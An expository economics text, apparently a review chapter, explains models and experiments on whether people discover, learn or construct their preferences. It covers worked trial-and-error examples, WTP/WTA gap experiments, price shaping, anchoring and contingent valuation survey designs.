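Suppose bread is worth 65 points a unit to Alice and she buys 3 units of food a round. She has never tried mangosteen. Her guess is that it is worth 60, and she thinks its value is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 85. Ten more rounds will follow this one, and mangosteen will be on sale in half of them. It costs the same as bread, and one unit is enough to learn from. (The numbers come from an online experiment by Delaney and colleagues.)

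If she swaps one unit of bread for mangosteen, she expects to lose 65 − 60 = 5 points now. If it turns out to be worth less than 65, she goes back to bread and loses nothing more. If its value v is above 65, she gains v − 65 on every unit she buys from then on. Her expected gain per later unit is

E[max(v − 65, 0)] = ∫₆₅⁸⁵ (v − 65)/50 dv = 20²/100 = 4

She can expect 3 × 10 × 1/2 = 15 chances to buy a unit of mangosteen, so the expected later gain is 15 × 4 = 60. She should try it, even though there is a 60% chance she will like it less than bread.

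Suppose instead that her guess is 45, so the value could be anywhere from 20 to 70. Trying mangosteen once now carries an expected loss of 20. The expected gain per later unit is only 5²/100 = 0.25, or 3.75 over 15 units, so she doesn't try it. She won't try it later either, because with fewer rounds left there is even less to gain. But there is a 10% chance that mangosteen is better than bread, so about one woman in ten with this guess never discovers that she would prefer it.

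None of these women is making a mistake by not trying the fruit, since each would give up 20 points for an expected gain of 3.75. A shop could tempt them with a discount worth 17 points on the first unit, but the discount would cost more than they could expect to gain from the fruit. The discount might be a good investment for the shop, but it makes sense as a way of helping the women only if somebody has reason to think their guesses are too low.

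### Who learns least

If Alice guesses that a fruit is worth 50, she gives up 15 to try it and expects to gain 15, so she should try any fruit she guesses is worth more than 50. The same calculation gives the threshold in other circumstances.

| Change to the example | Guess above which a trial pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 |
| Five rounds remain instead of ten | 52.8 |
| Mangosteen is on sale in a quarter of the rounds instead of half | 52.8 |
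| She values each round 10% less than the one before | 52.1 |
| She can afford six units a round instead of three | 47.6 |
| She has to eat three units to learn anything | 54.5 |
| Her usual food is worth 75 instead of 65 | 60 |
| The true value could be up to 49 points from her guess, instead of 25 | 35.6 |

These changes go in the directions Delaney and colleagues predict. People learn less about their tastes if they are impatient, poor, risk averse or have little time left. They are least likely to learn about goods that are rare or expensive, come only in large quantities, or look unappealing before they try them. Delaney and colleagues worry that some of these characteristics are more common among people who are already disadvantaged.

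More uncertainty encourages Alice to try a fruit that she expects to be worse than bread, because she can go back to bread if the fruit turns out badly. But if she is risk averse and expects the fruit to be slightly better than bread, more uncertainty can make her stick with bread.

The size of the first trial probably matters most for large decisions. You can try a mangosteen by buying one, but it is hard to try out a career or a marriage without giving up a lot. Delaney and colleagues also mention donations to charity, where the donor may never find out what her money did and so may not learn the value of her choice even after making it.

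The order in which Alice meets the fruits also affects what she learns. Suppose she guesses that rhubarb is worth 52 to her, and it could be worth as much as 77. If bread is the only alternative, she gives up 13 by trying rhubarb but expects to gain 21.6, so she tries it. If she has already learned that kumquats are worth 80 and can always get them, rhubarb can't be better, so she doesn't try it. Two people with the same tastes and the same first guesses can therefore end up knowing different things about their own tastes.

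A longer life helps, but it doesn't guarantee that Alice will learn everything. If she lived for ever and didn't discount the future, even a small gain per round would eventually outweigh the loss from any trial with some chance of success. With a guess of 45, though, she expects to gain only 0.375 points a round. If she values each round 2% less than the one before, all her future gains together are worth about 18 points, less than the 20 she gives up for the trial.

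### Why settled choices can be wrong

Alice's choices will change while she is learning. She may choose apples over kumquats one week and kumquats over apples the next, because she tasted a kumquat in between. But she changes her mind only after trying a new fruit, and there are only so many fruits. Eventually she will have tried every fruit she is ever going to try, and from then on she will always make the same choice when the same fruits are on sale.

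Two people can therefore choose equally steadily even if only one of them knows her own tastes. Suppose one woman has tried every fruit and likes bread best, while another has tried none because she guesses that they are all worth 45. Both buy bread every day. A machine that took steady purchases as proof of a settled preference could be wrong about the second woman.

Some of this ignorance is harmless. In Delaney and colleagues' example, Alice will never learn whether rotten mango is more disgusting than rotten guava. Her ignorance causes a loss when she would have liked an untried fruit better than what she buys. The expected loss falls as she learns more, but the theory allows part of it to last forever.

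The theory also predicts that people will become increasingly pessimistic about the things they haven't tried. Delaney and colleagues argue for this informally but don't prove it. Suppose two fruits are each worth 70 to Alice, but she guesses 85 for the first and 48 for the second. She buys the first and learns that she overrated it. She doesn't buy the second, because her guess is below her threshold of 50, so she never learns that she underrated it. As she tries the fruits that look good to her, the ones she has underrated make up a growing share of those left.

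The predicted bias depends on how well people understand their own ignorance, however, as well as on how they sample. It appears if each of her guesses is the true value plus a random error and she takes the guess at face value. If she knew that her lowest guesses tended to be too low, she could raise them. If her guesses are well calibrated, so that the fruits she guesses at 45 are worth 45 on average, she still misses the good ones among them, but she isn't too pessimistic about the group as a whole.

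### Choices that reveal uncertainty about taste

A person's ordinary purchases can look the same whether or not she knows her tastes, so some theorists have asked which other choices would show whether she does. In *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017), an observer watches a person choose, at the same time, what to consume today and which menu to choose from tomorrow.

In Cooke's main example, another Alice usually commutes by bus. Uber has just come to her city, and she thinks she will probably like it less. If she is taking the bus today, she doesn't mind buying a pass that commits her to the bus tomorrow. If she is taking an Uber today, she would rather keep both options open. The objective facts about the two services are the same in both cases, so her wish to keep her options open when she takes the Uber suggests that she expects to learn something about her taste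 from the ride.

The observer can also find out what she thinks she might learn. Suppose she is about to take an Uber ride, and thinks it equally likely that a ride will turn out to be worth £3 or £7 to her. The observer offers her a voucher that she can exchange tomorrow for either another ride or a fixed amount of cash. If the cash is £4, she will choose the ride when it has turned out to be worth £7 and the cash when it has turned out to be worth £3, so the voucher is worth 1/2 × £7 + 1/2 × £4 = £5.50 to her.

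| Cash option | Voucher's value if she expects £3 or £7 | Voucher's value if she is sure of £5 |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| £4 | £5.50 | £5.00 |
| £6 | £6.50 | £6.00 |
| £8 | £8.00 | £8.00 |

In both columns a ride is worth £5 on average, but the uncertain woman will pay more for the voucher when the cash is £4 or £6. On a graph of the voucher's value to her against the amount of cash, the line is flat up to £3, rises by 50p per pound up to £7, and then rises pound for pound. It bends at the two values she thinks possible, and the slope of 1/2 between them is the probability she gives to the ride being worth less than the cash. Cooke proves that choices among two-option menus like these are enough to recover what she expects to learn from today's consumption.

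Cooke's method requires unusual data, because people rarely buy the right to choose from a menu, and even more rarely price dozens of such rights before trying the product. The method also needs a common scale, which the paper builds from lotteries between an outcome the person is sure is the best and one she is sure is the worst.

Experimentation gives weaker evidence but is easier to observe. Alice takes the bus this morning because she expects to walk to a new job tomorrow. During the day she hears that she will stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. She may have switched because she could now use what she learned from the ride, though an observer might think her preference had reversed. Cooke suggests looking for the same pattern in doctors who prescribe antidepressants, since it is hard to predict which drug will suit which patient. A doctor might give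 a patient who will return a less promising drug that reveals more about what to try next, and give an identical patient who won't come back the drug that seems most likely to work.

Experimentation of this kind shows that the person is uncertain which option is better. She may also be uncertain if she doesn't experiment, like the woman who guesses that mangosteen is worth 45 and doesn't think trying it is worthwhile.

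Even with complete data on such choices, Cooke's observer can't always recover Alice's full beliefs about how her tastes are related. If her taste for Uber is related to her taste for its competitor Lyft, the observer may be able to work out only how much she would expect to like Lyft after learning how much she likes Uber. Cooke shows that the observer can recover her full beliefs in two special cases: when her tastes for different things are unrelated, and when she learns at least as much from one option as from any other, as she might from a sampler platter.

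*Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016) uses sequences longer than two periods. Cooke describes its model as one in which a person who has tried two things learns which she prefers, but not how much she values either. An observer can infer what she expects to learn at each stage from which sequences of consumption make her want to keep her options open afterwards. This reveals more about her learning than two periods can, but the observer needs to know her preferences over long plans in which each choice leads to another menu.

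### A test that uses dates

The tests in *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) need much less data. They use a record of what was on offer and what the person chose, listed in the order the choices were made. In one example, a traveller new to Indian food makes the four choices below. In another, the same choices come in a different order.

| On offer | Chosen | Day in the first record | Day in the second record |
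|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl, paneer, dosa | Paneer | 1 | 3 |
| Dahl, paneer | Dahl | 2 | 4 |
| Paneer, dosa | Paneer | 3 | 1 |
| Dahl, dosa | Dahl | 4 | 2 |

Both travellers choose paneer over dahl once and dahl over paneer once. The first makes these choices before having tried both dishes, so the reversal could be part of finding out what they like. The second has tried both by the end of day 2 and still reverses on days 3 and 4. In the simplest version of the model, choices have to be consistent only among dishes the person has already tried, so the first record passes and the second fails.

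The model doesn't allow for the possibility that the second traveller just wanted a change after eating paneer the day before, or likes the two dishes equally. But a traveller who orders a new dish every day can't fail the test, because none of those choices has to agree with any other.

Ferreira and Gravel also describe stricter versions. In one, the traveller starts with a ranking of the untried dishes and moves a dish in that ranking only after tasting it. In another, people know what will be on offer later. They may be more willing to try something that will be available again, because they can use what they learn, or less willing if they fear getting hooked.

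### What the models take for granted

Delaney and colleagues deliberately make learning easy for Alice. For example, she can tell how much each item in a meal contributed to her enjoyment. If she noticed only how good the whole meal was, and always ate the same cheese with the same bread, she couldn't tell which of them she liked. What she learned would then depend a good deal on which items she got together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this kind of exposure and finds that bundles favouring popular items slow preference discovery, while bundles that break up the usual combinations speed it up. A dominant platform could therefore keep demand biased through what it shows people.

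Other simplifications make learning look harder than it is. Delaney and colleagues don't let Alice learn about oranges from apples, and they acknowledge that she might learn something by imagining a meal without eating it. Cooke's assumptions also exclude learning by introspection. But people seem to learn about their preferences before consuming anything. Klein, Walsh and Zhang find that online shoppers at first underestimate how sensitive they are to price and revise their estimate as they search.

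Cooke's model can fail if tastes change in ways people foresee. Suppose Alice would commit to taking an Uber tomorrow if she took one today, but would commit to the bus if she took the bus today. This looks like a habit she expects to form. The model rules it out because, once she has committed, she has no later choice in which to use what she learns from today's ride.

None of these tests can show that the taste existed before the trial. Suppose Alice has no particular liking for Uber until her first ride, when an accident such as a chatty driver permanently fixes its value to her at £3 or £7. If she thinks the two values are equally likely, she will value each voucher just as someone would who expects, with the same odds, to discover an existing value. A traveller whose lasting tastes form at the first bite will likewise pass Ferreira and Gravel's test. The online experiment by Delaney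 and colleagues, which used induced values, can't show this either.

Which account is true doesn't affect Alice's decision. She needs to know how likely she is to enjoy later rides, and the probabilities are the same in both cases.

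## Laboratory experiments on whether experience reveals preferences or shapes them

An economist testing Plott's hypothesis needs to know whether Alice's taste for Uber existed before her first ride, though Alice can choose sensibly without knowing. Laboratory experiments only partly support the hypothesis. Some odd patterns in people's choices fade with practice, but others don't. In several experiments, practice also drew people's valuations towards prices that carried no information about what the goods were worth to them.

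Experimenters can separate the kinds of learning in two ways. One is to give a token an induced value of, say, £5 and watch what a participant bids for it. She has no taste to discover, so if her bids get closer to £5 with practice, she is learning how the auction works or making fewer slips. The other is to train people until they know the rules, ask for bids on an unfamiliar drink, let them taste it and ask again. If the bids change, learning the rules can't explain it. Preference discovery is a plausible explanation, but so is learning facts about the drink, such as how sweet it is.

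### Learning to bid when the value is known

In a Vickrey or second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a token is worth £5 to you. If you bid £4, you won't pay any less when you win, but you will miss a bargain whenever the best rival bid is between £4 and £5. If you bid £6, you will overpay whenever the best rival bid is between £5 and £6. So your best bid is £5. The same reasoning applies to the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a random price replaces the rival bids and you buy at that price if you bid at least that much.

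*Revealing Consumers' Willingness-To-Pay* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2002) compared the two methods with a sample of French consumers. It measured how far bids were from the true values and how widely they were scattered, and found that the auction worked better after the study's training. Delaney and colleagues cite the published version as evidence that people can converge on an induced value through repeated choice. This convergence is institutional learning, because the experimenters had set the values.

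Noussair and colleagues suspected that the auction did better partly because of how much mistakes cost. Suppose a token is worth £8 to you and you bid £7. If the price is equally likely to be anything up to £10, the mistake costs you 5p on average. In an auction against four rivals who are each equally likely to bid anything up to £10, it costs about 8p. But if the token is worth £5 and you bid £4, the mistake still costs 5p with the random price and less than 2p in the auction. People may take a long time to notice losses this small. A participant's early bids for a mug can therefore be wrong even if she knows exactly how much she likes it.

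### Ten invented fruits

Delaney and colleagues used induced values to study which options people try. In their online experiment, run in February 2018, 646 people bought food over 10 or 20 rounds, with enough money for three or six units a round. Bread was always available and was worth 65 points a unit. Ten fictional fruits each had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which differed from person to person. Half the fruits had a 25% chance of being available in any round, and the other half had a 50% chance.

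For each fruit, participants saw a starting guess equal to its true value plus a random error of up to 25 points for some people and up to 49 for others. Once they bought a unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. They earned a dollar for every 1,000 points, or $4.80 on average, plus 50 cents for answering a questionnaire.

| Result at the end | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
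|---|---|---|
| Had tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every fruit that was better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Had tried every fruit that looked better than bread, but not every fruit that was better | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

The third row shows that about a third of participants were at risk of a lasting loss. Going only by the starting guesses, they had no reason to try anything else, but they were still missing at least one fruit they would have preferred to bread. Delaney and colleagues also used a stricter definition, which counts only people who had tried every fruit worth trying for what they might learn, and it puts about one in eight at risk. The first figure is probably closer to how people behaved, since three-quarters of those with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five.

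Much of this fits the theory of Alice and her mangosteen. People tried more fruits if they had more rounds or more money, and they were less likely to try fruits that were rare or looked unpromising. Their choices reversed mainly in the early rounds. But they were less sophisticated than Alice. People with 20 rounds had more to gain from early experiments than people with 10, yet they didn't try more fruits in the first round. And in 21% of choices, people bought something they knew to be worth less than another item on sale, although the difference was usually under ten points.

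The theory also predicted growing pessimism about untried fruits. The starting guesses were right on average, but after 20 rounds the guesses for the fruits still untried were about 15 points too low. Delaney and colleagues describe this as a bias in people's beliefs. However, they counted the number on the screen as the belief, so the experiment couldn't show whether people took the guesses for untried fruits at face value.

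A computer had set the "tastes" in advance, so the experiment shows only how people sample when their tastes are already fixed. It can't show that anyone's liking for celeriac existed before they tried it.

### When buying and selling prices come together

Economists have mostly tested Plott's hypothesis on real goods by studying the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, which is the least money a person would take to give something up. In standard theory the two should be almost equal for something like a mug, but owners usually ask for much more than buyers offer. Lindsay (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, describes a simple demonstration by Jack Knetsch, in which 89% of students who received a mug preferred it to a bar of chocolate, but only 10% of those who received the chocolate preferred the mug. This pattern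 is known as the endowment effect.

If the gap is a beginner's mistake, it should shrink with practice. Lindsay collects the experiments that have tested this, including those of Coursey, Hovis and Schulze (1987), Shogren and colleagues (1994 and 2001) and Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001).

| Experiment | What people traded | Method | Rounds | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursey and colleagues | Tasting a bitter liquid | Second-price auction | 5–10 | Shrank |
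| Shogren and colleagues, 1994 | Chocolate and mugs | Second-price auction | 5 | Closed |
| Shogren and colleagues, 1994 | Food safety | Second-price auction | 20 | Persisted |
| Shogren and colleagues, 2001 | Chocolate and mugs | Second-price auction | 10 | Closed |
| Shogren and colleagues, 2001 | Chocolate and mugs | Random price | 10 | Persisted |
| Knetsch and colleagues | Mugs | Second-price auction | 6 | Closed |
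| Knetsch and colleagues | Mugs | Ninth-price auction | 6 | Widened |

The gap often closes, as Plott would expect. But in Shogren and colleagues' 2001 experiment, people traded the same goods for the same number of rounds, and the gap closed under one auction procedure but not the other. If people had been learning how much they liked mugs, the procedure shouldn't have mattered so much, so something about the auction was changing their bids.

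Experience outside the laboratory also seems to matter. In 2003 the economist John List reported that the most experienced traders of sports memorabilia showed no endowment effect. He later repeated the mug and chocolate experiment at a sportscard show. Among ordinary visitors, 77% of those given a mug preferred the mug, compared with 19% of those given chocolate. Among dealers, the figures were 53% and 56%, so the starting item made no real difference.

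People who don't mind parting with their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. To address this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, arranged for participants to gain market experience. His results support the view that experience alone can remove the effect.

It is less clear what the dealers had learned. They had spent years trading cards, which can't have taught them how much they liked mugs. They may instead have got used to thinking of their possessions as stock. Lindsay notes Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people aren't reluctant to sell in routine commercial transactions. List's results therefore show that the endowment effect can be unlearned, but not that anyone discovered a preference.

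### Plott and Zeiler's defence

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap comes from misunderstandings about the experiment. They combined the precautions that earlier researchers had used separately, including detailed training, paid practice and anonymity. With these in place, people who owned mugs and people who didn't gave similar valuations.

This result supports the view that preferences are stable, but it isn't evidence that people discover them. For the gap to disappear, participants had to learn that it was in their interest to state their true value for a mug, which is institutional learning, but they didn't have to learn anything about the mugs themselves.

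Isoni, Loomes and Sugden replied in 2011 that the same procedures didn't close the gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler had used lotteries in the practice rounds, and their original data showed the gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment and found it again, though they confirmed that the procedures closed the gap for mugs. Plott and Zeiler answered that the lottery rounds were meant for training and weren't suitable for measuring the gap. That caution is reasonable for the early rounds, but the lottery gap persisted as people learned the procedure, when it should have shrunk if misunderstanding were the whole explanation.

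One of Lindsay's own experiments suggests that people carry habits from one market to another. Participants traded lotteries, sometimes with equal information and sometimes with some traders knowing more than others. The gap faded only when everyone had the same information. It makes sense to be wary of trading with someone who knows more than you, but people didn't adjust immediately when Lindsay switched from one arrangement to the other. He concluded that they were following rules of thumb, which might also explain why an experienced haggler asks too much in her first laboratory auction.

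### Prices that pull bids towards them

*Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) offers another explanation for the closing gap. If shaping moves people's valuations towards the prices they see, a second-price auction will close the gap whether or not people are discovering their preferences.

Suppose ten buyers would bid from £1 to £10 for a mug, in £1 steps, and ten sellers would ask from £6 to £15. After seeing a price, everyone moves their bid or ask halfway towards it. In a second-price auction, buyers see the second-highest bid, £9, and sellers see the second-lowest ask, £7. In a ninth-price auction, eight people trade, and the price is the ninth-highest bid, £2, for buyers and the ninth-lowest ask, £14, for sellers.

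| | Average bid | Average ask | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | £5.50 | £10.50 | £5.00 |
| After a second-price auction | £7.25 | £8.75 | £1.50 |
| After a ninth-price auction | £3.75 | £12.25 | £8.50 |

Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found the same pattern with real mugs and groups of ten. With practice, bids rose and asks fell in the second-price auctions, but the reverse happened in the ninth-price auctions. People do best by bidding honestly in both, so if practice had been revealing what the mug was worth to them, the gap between bids and asks should have closed in both. The many second-price experiments are therefore hard to count as evidence that experience reveals preferences.

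To test the two explanations, Tufano gave 200 students a 30 ml sample of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sweet fizzy drink, and asked how much he would have to pay them to drink another 60 ml. They took part in six rounds, in randomly formed groups of five or seven. The price in each group was the middle asking price, and anyone who had asked for less drank the mixture straight away and received that price at the end. If people were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the groups' average asking prices should have stayed similar, since random groups should dislike it about equally on average. If prices were shaping their valuations, each group should have settled around its own price.

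The groups' asking prices diverged over the rounds. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in the first round, about what chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth. Over the same period, the variation between groups tripled and the variation within them halved.

Tufano also estimated that people moved 77% of the way towards the last price each time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a woman's asking price varies randomly around £1, a lower price will usually follow a high one, and she will seem to be moving towards any price near £1. But random variation wouldn't make whole groups drift apart. Perhaps some students reasoned that if other people would accept 20p to drink a glass, another one couldn't be so bad. They had all just tasted the drink, though, so they should have learned little from the price.

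### When a mistake costs nothing

Bids can also move towards a price because people correct mistakes that cost them money, which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call market discipline. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £5 to Ann, but she asks £7 for it. If the price is £6, she misses a sale that would have left her £1 better off, so next time she should ask for less. This brings her closer to both the price and her true value. If the price is £10, she sells at £10 whether she asks £5 or £7, so she has no reason to notice her mistake. If she then asks £9 because she has seen a price of £10, she moves closer to the price but further from her true value.

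Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) tested such cases experimentally in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* Their 204 participants sold lotteries in three auctions of eight rounds each. In one auction, the experimenters influenced the price people expected before anyone had traded. In the others, they identified people for whom prices were so good or so bad that a mistake cost them nothing, and tracked how their valuations changed. They then put the same people into markets where mistakes did cost money.

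Valuations moved towards the uninformative prices in both parts of the experiment. Market discipline sometimes weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, and in some circumstances more trading may have strengthened it. Even so, Isoni and colleagues rejected the idea that preferences are completely malleable. They thought people had underlying preferences of some kind and outside influences could have a lasting effect on them.

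Shaping doesn't appear in every experiment. When List and Shogren auctioned sandwiches with different risks of contamination, bids moved only slightly towards past prices, and this effect disappeared when people had fuller information about the food. Some apparent shaping may therefore be people sensibly using a price as a clue. Tufano also notes that Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found no significant movement towards past prices.

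### Inconsistencies that survive practice

If practice uncovers coherent preferences, it should remove more than one kind of inconsistency. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) therefore tracked two: the gap between bids and asks, and preference reversal, in which people choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot.

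Their long shot was a 19% chance of £18, and the safer bet was an 81% chance of £4. For each bet, 175 students took part in six rounds of buying and six of selling, in groups of five or seven, and at the end they chose between the two bets. The price was the middle valuation in the group. If everyone else moves towards that valuation, it is still the middle one, so shaping can't account for changes in the price. The first two rows below therefore include only the person in each group whose valuation set the price. The other rows include all 175 students.

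| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between asks and bids for the long shot | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Gap between asks and bids for the safer bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Chose the safer bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 people | 42 people |
| Chose the long shot, asked more for the safer bet | 10 people | 19 people |
| Chose the safer bet, bid more for the long shot | 39 people | 41 people |
| Chose the long shot, bid more for the safer bet | 10 people | 12 people |

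By round 6, neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports Plott's hypothesis, because the design rules out shaping as the cause. But preference reversals were about as common as before, and most still went in the usual direction.

Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two problems have different causes. Sellers may ask too much at first because they are used to haggling, and stop doing so once they understand the auction. A person pricing the long shot may start from the £18 prize and not reduce it enough to reflect the small chance of winning. Learning the rules of the auction gives her no reason to change that method. If she had a settled value for the bet, she could check her answer against it, but she may be working out the value anew each time someone asks, which would be preference construction. Consistent with this, the differences between people's asks and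 bids were almost as scattered in round 6 as in round 1.

Plott could reply that people had nothing to learn from, because they traded lotteries six times and played out the bets only at the end.

Feedback sometimes makes choices more consistent. Most people would rather have £3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of £4,000, but many would also rather have a 20% chance of £4,000 than a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance divided by four, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the £3,000 option in the first pair should prefer it in the second. Delaney and colleagues report that in van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), repeated choices reduced violations of this kind, known as the Allais paradox, when people received feedback but not when they didn't.

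It is unclear what people learned from the feedback. They may have found out how much losing bothered them, which is preference discovery, or got a better sense of what an 80% chance means, which is factual learning. Lindsay found that feedback had the opposite effect on the gap between buying and selling prices, which faded when lotteries stayed unresolved and persisted when people saw the result after every round. So Plott's supporters can't assume that more feedback always brings people closer to consistent choices.

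People can learn to be consistent if inconsistency costs them enough money. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and Chu (1990), who made participants with inconsistent preferences trade in circles and lose money each time round. The participants soon stopped giving inconsistent answers. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Four years later, Cherry and Shogren found that using hypothetical examples to explain how inconsistency could be exploited had similar effects. These participants learned to avoid giving answers that someone could exploit. They can hardly have discovered how much they would enjoy seeing a bear, since the experiments did not include that experience.

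Practice may even add inconsistencies. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) concluded in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies* that market experience also creates new anomalies. This is hard to reconcile with Plott's view that people gradually correct their mistakes, since practice then shouldn't produce new kinds of mistake.

### Arbitrary starting points

Psychologists and economists who think people construct their preferences often cite anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people say something is worth. Alevy, Landry and List (2008) call it perhaps the strongest evidence for constructed preferences, though they say nobody had specified when it would influence market outcomes.

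In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy items such as wine and computer accessories at a price made from the last two digits of their social security numbers, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered considerably more, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. The researchers call this coherent arbitrariness because the students' comparisons made sense even though the overall level of their offers was arbitrary. In other experiments, the influence of an anchor, such as the first price here, persisted when people valued goods in repeated markets.

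If they are right, coherent choices are poor evidence that a person had preferences before anyone asked. She could invent a value for the first wine and then price the others sensibly in relation to it, and someone who saw only her later answers would see no sign that she had invented the first.

Later experiments found less evidence that anchors affect prices. Before the first auction, Tufano asked his students whether they would repeat their drink for 5p, 25p or £1.25, and the amount had no significant effect on their asking prices. He had borrowed the idea, and a similar drink, from Ariely and colleagues. He suspected that his anchors failed because he asked people to accept or reject 30 listed prices, whereas Ariely and colleagues had asked them to name a price. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment in which people named their price for listening to unpleasant sounds,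 and found a much weaker effect than the original. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) used a plainly random price as the anchor for a bottle of wine and found no anchoring effect in a large sample.

An anchoring effect doesn't prove that people had no preference beforehand, either. Suppose you feel you'd need to be paid somewhere between £1 and £2 to drink a glass of the vinegar drink. A low anchor might lead you to say £1.10 and a high one £1.90, but neither would get you to drink it for 5p. You would have a real but vague preference, and you would make up only the exact figure on the spot. Loomes and colleagues think many people's valuations are imprecise in this way.

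### Which designs can tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions only in some experiments.

| Design | If people are learning the rules | If they are discovering a taste | If prices are shaping their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group trades a real good repeatedly | Bids settle | Bids settle | Bids settle |
| People trade tokens with an induced value | Bids approach the induced value | There is no taste to discover | Bids move towards the price, even if it is far from the induced value |
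| After practice, a random half taste the good, and nobody sees a price | Both halves bid alike | The tasters' bids change | Both halves bid alike |
| Random groups trade a real good, each at its own price | The groups' averages stay similar | The groups' averages stay similar | The groups' averages drift apart |

Most of the experiments on the closing gap are of the first kind, so they can't settle the matter. Many also gave people no chance to consume anything between rounds, and Loomes and colleagues stress that repeated trading isn't repeated consumption. A student who sells a mug six times without drinking from it can learn about her taste for it only by thinking. Plott's account does include reflection, but six rounds of bidding are a poor test of whether people discover what they like by trying it.

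The third design comes closest to testing preference discovery directly, but it is surprisingly rare. Lindsay used a similar design in an experiment with crisps and lemonade. Before offering people a swap, he had some of them taste, own or choose goods, while others did none of these. The endowment effect was weaker than in earlier experiments, and its strength varied with the kind of experience. But the difference he emphasises depended on whether people had received their item in one step or two. He also measured willingness to swap, which can stay the same even if tasting changes how much someone likes both goods.

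A researcher could combine the last two designs by having randomly assigned groups taste a drink repeatedly, showing each group a different price, and then asking everyone weeks later, with no price shown, how much they value the drink. If the groups' valuations had diverged during the tastings but were similar weeks later, the prices had only affected their answers temporarily. A persistent difference would mean that the prices had changed something more lasting.

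Even this wouldn't show whether a taste existed before the first sip. Varying the setting of the first sip would help. Some people would have it in a pleasant room and others in an unpleasant one, and then everyone would have many more sips in the same neutral place. If people were discovering an existing taste, the effect of the first room should fade as they gathered better evidence. If it never faded, the first sip had probably helped to create the taste. But even if it did fade, the taste could have formed over the later sips.

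## Surveys that teach respondents before asking what they would pay

Laboratory participants can taste a drink before they price it, but people can't experience a proposed wetland before it exists. Governments want to know whether people would think such a project worth its cost, and since wetlands aren't sold in a market, economists ask people directly. In contingent valuation, a respondent reads about a project and says what she would pay for it, or whether she would pay a given price. In a choice experiment, she chooses repeatedly between options that differ in their features and price, and economists work out from her choices what each feature is worth to her.

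Suppose a woman refuses to pay an extra £20 a year in council tax for a restored wetland. She may not know that wetlands reduce flooding, or she may have misread the question as a request for a donation. She may also never have considered how much she cares about wading birds. Telling her about flooding or explaining the question would teach her facts. Working out how much she cares about birds would be preference discovery, if she has a preference to discover. Needham, Czajkowski and colleagues (2018), in *What is the causal impact of information and knowledge*, think it unlikely that most respondents have well-defined preferences for complex and unfamiliar goods before a survey. Some economists therefore design surveys so that people can learn before they give the answers that count.

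### Asking more than once

In 1993, a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended asking each person a single yes-or-no question about one price. In theory, almost any other format gives some respondents a reason to misstate what they want, as Scheufele and Bennett explain. But researchers learn very little from one yes or no, so they often add a second question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no.

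The first price can then influence the second answer. Suppose a man would pay £40, but each price he sees moves his valuation halfway towards it. If the first price is £20, his valuation falls to £30, so he accepts £20 but refuses when the interviewer raises the price to £35. If the first price is £60, his valuation rises to £50, so he refuses £60 but accepts when the interviewer lowers the price to £35.

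Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, used repeated valuation to test three explanations for people's answers. If people have well-formed preferences that a single question can reveal, the first price should have no influence at any stage. If they discover their preferences through repetition and experience, as Plott proposed, its influence should fade. If their answers are coherent but depend on an arbitrary starting point, its influence should last.

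Bateman and colleagues rejected the first and third ideas. With repetition, respondents' answers converged towards what standard theory predicts, and the design overturned the usual findings of bias and anchoring in paired questions. This counts against the view that an arbitrary first number permanently fixes people's values. It is weaker evidence that respondents were discovering their preferences, since they were also getting used to an odd way of being asked about money.

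Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues (2015), in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information*, add a fourth possibility, that answers are both arbitrary and inconsistent. They propose methods for sorting preferences into the four kinds and apply them to the premiums people in Chile would pay for renewable energy. They call well-formed and discovered preferences rational and the other two kinds irrational, and argue that policy should rely only on valuations that show rational preferences.

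To see how far a pattern of answers can support this sorting, suppose researchers ask people to value several projects in turn. They always give half the respondents a low starting price and the other half a high one.

| Respondents' preferences | Gap between the halves on the first project | Gap on the last project | Each person's answers fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | No | No | Yes |
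| Discovered through repetition | Yes | No | By the end |
| Shaped by the starting price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrary and inconsistent | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | No |
| Well formed, but people misunderstood the question at first | Yes | No | By the end |

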